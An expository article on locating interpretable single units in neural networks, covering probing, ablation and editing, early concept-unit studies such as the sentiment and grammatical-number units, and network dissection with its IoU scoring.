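# Concept neurons, knowledge neurons and skill neurons: locating interpretable units in deep networks

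## Units, concepts and three senses of locating something

Concept neurons, knowledge neurons and skill neurons are single units of artificial neural networks that researchers have matched with something a person can name. A concept neuron's activity tracks a concept in the input, such as "airplane". A knowledge neuron helps a language model express a particular fact, such as the capital of a country, according to a method that scores each neuron's contribution. A skill neuron is also found in a language model, and its activity after prompt tuning predicts the right answer to a task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Prompt tuning is a light form of training that adds a few trainable vectors to the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Reports of such units began to accumulate around 2012 in networks that classify images, and spread to facts and tasks in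 language models from about 2021.

A trained network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. If a fact or a skill sat in a few identifiable places, an engineer could inspect, correct or remove it without retraining the whole model. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) lists controlling bias and removing redundant neurons among the hoped-for uses. Researchers disagree about whether facts and skills sit in such places, and part of the disagreement is over what "sit in" means. Most of the experiments used models that are now small or old: VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014; BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words; and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019.

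### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that were set in training and stay the same for every input, and outputs a new list. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, called its activation, and it changes with the input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

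In a convolutional network, the type used in most early work on images, a unit is a filter, a small patch of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Its output is a grid of numbers called the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A unit that tracked airplanes would have high values over the airplane and low ones over the surrounding sky. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for one position within it, while others call the filter itself a neuron. The whole channel is the relevant unit when asking whether a unit stands for a concept, since an airplane can appear anywhere in a picture.

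Modern language models mostly use the Transformer, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token position. Every Transformer layer updates the hidden state twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward layer, or FFN, processes each position separately. The FFNs hold about two-thirds of a Transformer's parameters by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the layer as

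FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the hidden state, f is a function such as ReLU, and K and V are weight matrices with one row per neuron. Row i of K, written kᵢ, is the neuron's input vector. The product x·kᵢ measures how well the hidden state matches it, and f turns the result into the activation, mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ). Row i of V, written vᵢ, is the neuron's output vector, and the output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of these:

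FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

So the input vector determines when a neuron is active and the output vector determines what it adds to the hidden state, which is why Geva and colleagues described FFNs as key-value memories. Their 16-layer model had 4,096 neurons in each FFN, or 65,536 in all. For a typical piece of text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active, so even a neuron with a clear role contributes one term to a sum of hundreds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula with the constant terms restored, and gives four neurons per dimension of the hidden state as the usual ratio.

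Papers on language models use the word "neuron" in different senses. Sajjad and colleagues apply it to any single dimension of any component's output, so BERT-base has 768 neurons in each layer's output and 64 in each attention head's. In the narrower sense, a neuron is one of the FFN's intermediate values, of which BERT-base has 3,072 per layer. A finding about one kind may not apply to the other, because the function f acts on each FFN neuron separately, giving each its own cut-off, whereas a dimension of the hidden state is one coordinate of a sum to which every layer adds.

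### One unit per concept, or many

The simplest way for a network to represent a concept is with a single unit used only for that concept, which is called a local code. In a distributed code, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each of those units is also part of the patterns for other concepts. Ten binary units can represent ten concepts under a local code, but a distributed code can use all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of their possible patterns. However, these patterns overlap and become hard to tell apart when several concepts are present at once.

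A designer can force a network to use a local code. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes concept bottleneck models, in which one layer has a separate neuron for each concept on a list. Training one requires data labeled with those concepts as well as for the task. Ordinary training doesn't impose this arrangement and often produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. A network may even represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions (superposition).

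Neuroscientists debate a similar question about brain cells. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) traces the term "grandmother cell", for a brain cell that stands for one particular person or thing, to a joke Jerome Lettvin told MIT students in 1969. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in epilepsy patients that fired for different pictures of one celebrity, and even for the written name. They rejected the label, however, in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). They argue that a small group of cells represents each person and that one cell can belong to several groups. For example, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that fired for Mr. T and for Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone.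 Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues instead that the brain uses grandmother cells widely.

Such recordings have not settled the matter because they cover only some pictures and some cells. In the screening session described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), the patient sees about 100 pictures, six times each. A cell that fires for only one of them is selective, but researchers cannot tell from this session how it would respond to other pictures, or how many cells beyond the reach of the electrodes fire for the same one. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, which removes the uncertainty about unrecorded cells. Testing as many inputs as the computing budget allows reduces the uncertainty about untested ones, but the recordings still don't show what the network does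 with the activation.

### Reading, intervention and editing

"The fact is in these neurons" can mean at least three things. An August 2026 preprint survey, not peer-reviewed, distinguishes representational, causal and editable localisation. These mean localisation by reading, by intervention and by editing.

Localisation by reading means that the information can be recovered from a small set of units. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a text is in German or whether a word is a verb. To find out how few units suffice, researchers restrict the probe to k units and measure its accuracy on examples that were not in its training set. A probe can achieve good accuracy by memorising the task, so careful studies also train it on a control task with arbitrary labels, where only memorising would help. The probe's design also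 affects whether the information looks local or distributed. Sajjad and colleagues explain that a penalty on the absolute size of the probe's weights (L1) drives most of them to zero and singles out a few neurons, whereas a penalty on their squares (L2) favours groups of neurons that work together. Lee and colleagues warn that because the probe is trained separately from the model, it may detect a correlation that the model does not use.

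Localisation by intervention means that changing a small set of units changes the behaviour in question and little else. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value and records what happens to the output. The researcher can also double the activation, or replace it with the value the unit would have had for a different input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. Researchers also have to measure behaviour that should stay the same, because damage to a network can lower its performance on many things at once. A null result is hard to interpret too, because if two units carry the same information, zeroing either one alone may change nothing. Researchers could test combinations, but 65,536 neurons form more than two billion pairs, before counting larger groups, and Sajjad and colleagues class the general problem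 as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently at scale. Some studies therefore start with an attribution score, which estimates how much each unit contributed to a particular output, and then test only the highest-scoring units by intervention.

In localisation by editing, the claim is that changing a small region of weights changes a stored association and leaves the rest intact. Unlike an ablation, which lasts only while the researcher holds the unit at zero, an edit permanently rewrites part of the model. Lee and colleagues give the example of an edit to GPT-2 that relocates the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Researchers can test such a claim by checking whether the new answer also appears when the question is reworded, whether the model still places other Paris landmarks in Paris, and whether an edit of the same size elsewhere in the network does worse. Without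 the last check, a successful edit shows only that this region is one place where the answer can be changed.

A unit can be located in one sense but not in another. It can hold information that no later layer uses, in which case a probe can read the information but ablating the unit does nothing. Conversely, a unit whose activation is the same for every input carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on that constant, so that zeroing it ruins the output. A unit that matters under ablation can also be a poor place to write a new fact, because the same weights serve other facts. An edit can also work by overriding an association that comes from somewhere else.

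### A feature written to two units

To see the differences, suppose that a layer has two units and represents one feature, "this text is in German", with strength s. In network A the activations are (s, 0), and the next layer reads the feature with the weights (1, 0). In network B the activations are (0.6s, 0.8s), and the next layer reads along the same direction with the weights (0.6, 0.8), so it receives 0.6 × 0.6s + 0.8 × 0.8s = 0.36s + 0.64s = s. The next layer receives the same signal in both networks, but ablating a unit affects them differently.

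| Activations | Signal with both units intact | Signal with unit 1 at zero | Signal with unit 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: (s, 0) | s | 0 | s |
| Network B: (0.6s, 0.8s) | s | 0.64s | 0.36s |

The two networks contain the same information, but network A encodes it in a single unit, while network B encodes it along a direction that combines both units. Zeroing either unit in network B weakens the signal without removing it.

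Probing would not reveal this difference. In network B, unit 1 carries 0.6s, so a probe using only that unit can recover s exactly by dividing by 0.6. A probe using only unit 2 can also recover s exactly, although noise in the activations would give unit 2 a slight advantage because its signal is larger. By the test of reading, the feature is therefore in both units individually, although neither supplies the whole signal that the next layer uses.

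Editing can also mislead because changing one weight can remove a feature carried by two units, even if that weight is attached to the unit with the smaller share. In network B, suppose the weight that the next layer places on unit 1 is changed from 0.6 to about −1.07. The layer then receives −0.64s from unit 1 and 0.64s from unit 2, which cancel, so the feature is gone. The edit could also affect any other features that pass through unit 1.

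### Compared with what?

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which of these cases applies, so a claim about a set of units needs comparisons, most commonly with random units. If zeroing ten chosen neurons lowers accuracy on a task, zeroing ten random neurons from the same layer shows how much of the drop would come from zeroing any ten neurons there. This test is fairly easy to pass because many of the random neurons may be inactive on the inputs in question, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. A better control uses neurons that are about as active as the chosen ones.

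Even if a chosen set of units beats random units, a researcher has to test the remaining units before claiming that the information is only in that set. If a probe on everything outside the set is as accurate as a probe on the set, or if the behaviour persists when the whole set is zeroed, the network also holds the information elsewhere.

There may also be other, equally good sets of units. One way to look for them is to exclude the chosen units and repeat the search. In network B, someone who stopped a probe search at unit 1 would have concluded that it was the German neuron. Repeating the search without unit 1 would have shown that unit 2 is just as accurate.

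## The first single units that tracked a concept, 2012 to 2019

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), presented at a conference in 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had to compress each frame into a code and rebuild the frame from it, with a penalty that favoured codes with few active units.

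They then searched the trained network for a unit that could tell faces from other things. The test set contained 13,026 faces and about 24,000 other pictures. For each unit they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified a picture as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold, and kept the threshold with the best accuracy. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, the share of pictures without one.

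Le and colleagues chose the unit and scored it on the same pictures, and with many units to choose from, one may do well by luck. This effect seems to have been small, because the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0%. The best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch taken from the training pictures, reached 74.0%. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which face-detection software found a face, its best unit fell to 72.5%. The original unit's advantage over a simple filter therefore came from the faces in the videos. The network also had a unit that detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with 76.7%, on tests with the same share of positive pictures.

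This is localisation by reading, with a single unit and a threshold as the probe. Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test pictures that activated the face unit most, and used numerical optimisation to generate the input that activated it most strongly; both methods produced faces. But the unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 pictures. Nobody changed its activation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network used it for anything.

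### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did use labels, but only for scenes. They trained a convolutional network to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 categories, such as bedroom and art gallery, without any labels for objects such as beds or paintings. They suspected that the network would learn to recognise objects anyway, because objects distinguish one kind of scene from another.

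To find out what each unit responded to, the researchers ran about 200,000 images through the network and picked out the ones that activated the unit most. To find which part of each image affected the unit, they covered an 11-pixel-wide square at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the activation changed. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the relevant regions of the top 60 images. They named the theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. To check quality, each set included three images that did not belong, which workers had to reject before they could submit their answers.

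A unit's precision was the percentage of its images that fitted the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional stage, which has 256 units, many of the themes were objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a particular appearance of the object. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the photographs (0.54). The other 115 units in that stage did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

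Most of this evidence consists of top-activating examples. Zhou and colleagues also compared the object units' activation maps with outlines people had drawn around objects in photographs, and many units matched well. They intervened only on the images, not on the units. For example, they kept removing objects from photographs of bedrooms as long as the network still recognised a bedroom, and the bed remained in 87% of cases. The network's answer therefore depended on the bed, but not necessarily on a "bed" unit.

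### Why the strongest examples mislead

According to the review *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the most prominent way to interpret single neurons is still to find or generate the inputs that activate them most. This method shows what is in the images that activate a neuron most, but it leaves out images that activate it weakly, which may show other things, and images of the same concept that do not activate it at all.

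Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how much can be missed by looking only at a unit's top images. They recorded units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 were Monarch butterflies. This precision of 98% made the unit a butterfly detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard. But the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 images included only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs gave an activation of zero. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, nearly all the images that passed were of something else, because only about one image in 580 was a Monarch and even a small fraction of the other images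 outnumbered them.

Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. They used the photographs' category labels in place of human judgement, so a unit that tracked a wing pattern, for example, would look less selective in their test than it was. They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. Their result still shows that a unit can have 98% precision on its top 60 photographs and miss most of the category.

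A clear theme among the images that most activate a unit is also weaker evidence that the unit is special than it seems. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared two sets of images in a network that reads handwritten digits: those that most activated each unit, and those that scored highest along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. The images for the random directions seemed to share themes just as clearly, such as a stroke in the same place. If almost any direction yields a nameable theme, finding one for a unit does not show that the network represents the concept in that unit in particular.

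The theme can also depend on the data the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer suggested a theme of song titles in one dataset, but the top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia were unrelated to song titles.

Generated images don't depend on a particular dataset, but they have not proved easier to interpret. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 images, each panel generated to activate one AlexNet unit strongly. For fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers they tested, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object in the panel. Even for these units, the object they named usually differed from the category of the photograph that activated the unit most.

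### Cells that follow the text

Similar findings in language models began with recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The usual type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which each unit has a memory cell whose value changes according to

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

Here cₜ is the cell's value at step t, and g is a candidate new value. The network sets the forget gate f and the input gate i between 0 and 1 at every step. The cell keeps its old value when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and replaces it with g when f is near 0 and i is near 1.

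Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They then coloured the text by the value of a single cell. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and held its value over a stretch of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could only pick up dependencies of up to 100 characters directly. Another tracked line length, starting high at the beginning of each line and falling with every character until the line ended. In the network trained on code, cells tracked comments and indentation depth.

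Karpathy and colleagues chose which cells and coloured passages to show and gave no score for either, so a quotation cell could have been right in 99% of the novel's quotations or in 70%. A coloured passage is still more informative than a list of top-activating inputs, because it also shows where the cell is inactive. The paper also showed that the LSTM as a whole beat a model limited to the previous 20 characters on characters that depend on distant context. Some part of the network therefore carried long-range information, but without an ablation nobody could say how much of it was in these cells.

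### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) measured how well a single unit tracked a concept and also intervened on that unit. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing whether a review was favourable. They then fitted a linear classifier to the model's final state on reviews with known sentiment, using an L1 penalty to drive most weights to zero, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than any other.

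Radford and colleagues tested the unit on film reviews from IMDb. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The gap of 0.58 percentage points suggests that the other units add little to this one. Radford and colleagues took it to mean that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in the one unit, but the other units could also hold the same information. Testing that would require a classifier trained on the remaining 4,095 units, and they did not report one.

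Radford and colleagues had the model write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1. At 1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, and one opened with "Great little item." They suggest that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed a handful of samples without counting how often the intervention worked, and they did not fix other units for comparison. So the unit can push the text towards either sentiment, but it isn't clear whether the model needs the unit to express sentiment.

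Units as clear as this one seem to be the exception. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) notes that most units in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, and analyses the whole hidden state instead. Radford and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's design was partly responsible for the clear unit, because its gates act on each cell separately, which may encourage the network to keep a feature in one cell. If they are right, such units may be harder to find in a Transformer's hidden state, which lacks these gates.

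### Grammatical number under ablation

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), the most thorough of these early studies, began with an ablation experiment on an existing LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. The experiment tested whether the LSTM preferred the right verb form after phrases such as "the boys near the car", where it has to remember that the subject is plural while it reads a singular noun. Lakretz and colleagues ran the test on the intact model, then repeated it with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn.

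Lakretz and colleagues found two units that stood out. Zeroing unit 776 damaged verb agreement with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 damaged agreement with singular ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, where guessing would score 50. The paper did not give exact values for small drops.

| Sentence begins | Intact model | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
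| the boys greet | 100 | drop under 10 | drop under 10 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | drop under 10 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | drop under 10 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | drop under 10 | drop under 10 |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | drop under 10 | 54.2 |

Each unit affected only one grammatical number, so general damage to the network cannot explain the result. Lakretz and colleagues also repeated their key findings in copies of the model trained from different random starting points. But they did not report how the ablations changed the model's predictions of other words, so it is unclear how specific the effect is outside this task.

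In the singular unit, the input gate opens at a singular subject and is nearly closed by the next noun, while the forget gate stays near 1, so the cell keeps its value until the verb. Another unit, number 1150, seems to control the timing. It is active from the subject to the verb and has exceptionally strong connections to both number units that push their forget gates up and their input gates down. Lakretz and colleagues first found it with a regression that predicted from the units' activity how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's structure. Zeroing all the units that the regression picked out impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing random groups of the same size did. They reported no separate ablation of unit 1150, so the evidence for its specific role is its activity and its connections.

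The network still handled short sentences when either number unit was zeroed (first row of the table), so some other part of it had to carry the number. A probe trained on all the units except 776 and 988 could read the subject's number for several words, but its answers reversed at the next noun because these other units had switched to that noun's number. Ten of them had output weights that favoured singular or plural verbs, and zeroing those ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten. The network therefore held grammatical number in at least two forms. Units 776 and 988 mattered most when another noun came between the subject and the verb, but they also mattered in some longer sentences without one. In sentences such as "the boys openly and deliberately greet the guy", zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 79.2%, and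 in the singular versions zeroing unit 988 lowered it from 98.7% to 82%.

### Ranking neurons by probe weight

Testing units one at a time requires a behaviour to measure. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues instead predicted linguistic labels from hidden states, which let them cover many properties at once. They recorded the hidden states of LSTM translation and language models for each word in 20,000 sentences and trained a linear probe to predict a label such as the word's part of speech. They then ranked the neurons, meaning single dimensions of the hidden state, by the absolute size of their weights in the probe. They trained the probe with both L1 and L2 penalties so that it would pick out single neurons without discarding groups that vary together.

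To check the ranking, they kept only the top 10% of neurons or only the bottom 10%. The figures below are for English parts of speech in a translation model, where the probe reached 93.5% accuracy with all the neurons.

| Neurons kept | Original probe, other neurons at zero | New probe trained on these neurons only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The large gap in the first column is partly a result of how the neurons were ranked. The bottom neurons are by definition the ones to which the original probe gave the smallest weights, so that probe was bound to fail when it used only them. Training a new probe on each set of neurons shrank the gap from 54 points to 8.5. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the neurons, but unevenly. Even the top 10% of neurons scored below the 91.6% accuracy achieved by giving every word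 its most frequent part of speech.

Some properties seemed to be concentrated in fewer neurons than others. A couple of neurons carried a quarter of the probe's weight for the names of months, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen neurons to reach the same share. The ten words that most activated the month neuron included eight months and May, which is also a verb, along with "presidential", so even this neuron was not perfectly selective for months.

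Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed neurons in the translation models. This did the most damage when they ranked neurons by how strongly each one's activity correlated with that of some neuron in a separately trained model, a method that uses no probe. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing neurons in the order of the probe's ranking did less harm. These ablations measured overall translation quality, so they don't show that a neuron ranked highly for verbs affects verbs in particular.

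### Scores without a common scale

By 2017 researchers had found units that tracked faces, lamps, quotation marks and sentiment, but they had no way to tell which unit tracked its concept best. Le and colleagues' 81.7% accuracy depended on the mix of pictures in the test set. If one picture in twenty showed a face, a unit that never fired would be 95% accurate. Zhou and colleagues' precision depended on the words the workers chose, because a broad theme such as "animal" fits more images than "spaniel". It also ignored all images below the top 60. Karpathy and colleagues did not score their units. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) similarly argues that inspecting the cells of recurrent networks one by one rarely leads to definite, quantitative conclusions and becomes less useful as the networks grow.

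A measure for comparing networks would need a fixed set of examples labeled with the concepts and the same rule for setting every unit's threshold. Its score would need to fall both when a unit fires without the concept and when the concept appears without the unit firing. Researchers could then count the concept units in two networks and compare the totals. Network dissection, a method published in 2017, provided such a measure for images. For language models, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) still lists the lack of a benchmark as an obstacle to comparing such methods.

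## Network dissection and the counting of concept units, 2017 to 2020

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that scores every unit in a layer of a convolutional image classifier against the same long list of visual concepts. The 2014 study of scene networks relied on workers' descriptions of the images that activated each unit most. Network dissection instead uses images already labeled for each concept and computes the score over all of them, including those that barely activate the unit.

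### From activation map to label

Bau and colleagues combined five existing image datasets into one, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). It covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, but most other labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Every concept has at least 10 example images, and the average is 491 for objects and 38 for scenes.

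The researcher runs all the pictures through the network and records each unit's activation map. Every unit then gets its own threshold, which it exceeds at only 1% of positions across the whole dataset. (The 2017 paper used 0.5%, and a larger study in 2020 used 1%.) The researcher enlarges the map to the size of the picture and treats everything above the threshold as the unit's active region. The intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well this region matches a concept:

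IoU = (pixels both active and in the concept) / (pixels active, in the concept, or both)

Both counts are totals over all the pictures, so each unit-concept pair has a single IoU score. The researcher labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept and discards the match if the score is below 4%. Bau and colleagues summarised each layer by counting the different concepts its units matched, so ten airplane units add only one to the total.

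### What an IoU of 4% means

An IoU of 4% is more overlap than it seems, because the activation threshold limits how high the score can go. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of pixels and a concept covers 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would overlap on 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all pixels. Their union would be 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0298, for an IoU of about 0.7%. If the whole active region lay inside the concept, the IoU would be 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%.

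If a concept such as a wall or the sky covers 20% of pixels, a unit active only within it scores just 0.01 / 0.20 = 5%, because the unit leaves most of the concept uncovered. No unit can reach 4% once a concept covers more than a quarter of all pixels. The table repeats the calculation for several concept sizes. Its last column gives the share of the active region that must lie on the concept for the unit to pass.

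| Pixels the concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Active region on the concept at an IoU of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 50% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 5% | 81% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 3.3% | cannot reach 4% |

The 4% rule is therefore lenient for rare concepts and strict for common ones. A unit can be labelled a detector for a concept that covers 2% of pixels even when 88% of the unit's active region lies outside that concept. The other 12% is about six times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is probably real, but "detector" overstates how closely the unit matches the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks.

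IoU itself has done well in later tests. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two checks on 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. The first randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, and the second added as many false labels as there were true ones. A usable score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first check and nearly all in the second, and only four other scores passed. The share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept, the measure used in the 2014 study, never fell in the second check, because extra labels cannot lower it.

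The threshold is a weaker part of the method. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested different scoring methods on units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how reliably each one ranked correct labels above wrong ones. IoU reached 0.81 and correlation, which uses the full range of activations, reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that reducing activations to "on" and "off" loses information, and that no single threshold suits all units.

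### Human judgements of the labels

Bau and colleagues showed workers the 15 pictures that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the pictures. They tested units from an AlexNet trained on scenes, but only those for which workers had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units met this condition, and workers accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns these units respond to.

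Like other tests on top images, this one cannot show whether the label fits weaker activations. In a later experiment on an image generator, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (*GAN Dissection*, 2018) found a unit that people labeled "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images. Network dissection labeled it "ceiling" because the unit was often active on ceilings too across 1,000 images.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used the new score to test whether single units are special. A layer with 256 units represents each position in a picture as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. They rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis measured a mixture of all the units, and then dissected the new axes as if they were units.

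Rotation loses no information, because if the next layer first reverses it, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. The same operation turns network A in the earlier example, which encodes "this text is in German" in one unit, into network B, which spreads it over two. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If nearly every direction in the space corresponded to some concept, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts as the original units.

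In an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of the scene network, reaching 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. So training tends to align concepts with units, although the upper layers can perform about as well without this alignment.

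The result seems to contradict *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which found themes just as clear along random directions as for single units. But that paper compared only the top images, which can make a less selective mixture of units look as selective as a single unit. In the extended study, the best rotated axis for heads also had highly consistent top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

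The rotation test shows that units in this layer are much more likely to match nameable concepts than random mixtures of units are. But a mixture chosen to match a particular concept might still do better than any single unit, and the layer kept about a fifth of its matches after rotation, so the test does not show that the network represents each concept in one unit.

### Comparing networks

Of the networks compared, ResNet-152 matched the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more matches than training on single objects. Early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while objects and parts became common in later ones.

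The ranking depends partly on the size of the layers. VGG-16, rather than ResNet, had the most distinct concepts as a share of all units in the layer. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number of concepts rose but accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

The training task also affected which concepts appeared. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, since its input contained no colour. Self-supervised networks like this one had many texture units but few object units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. About 54% of the units in the layer they examined kept their concept. When a unit changed, its old and new concepts often had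 similar shapes, textures or colours.

More concept units did not always mean higher accuracy. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concept units in AlexNet, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Three networks with different random starting weights had similar numbers of concept units, so chance in training seems a less likely explanation for the drop.

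### Fifty-one objects in VGG-16

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied network dissection to a VGG-16 that classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene with 53.3% accuracy, and added interventions on the units. They replaced Broden's labels with those of a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to pixels automatically, and so extended the list to 1,825 concepts. These labels are less reliable because the segmentation network's average IoU is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. Even a unit that tracked an object perfectly would score lower because of the segmentation network's mistakes.

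Together, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", had more than one matching unit. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer object classes (28) but more parts (25). The researchers also counted the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as parts.

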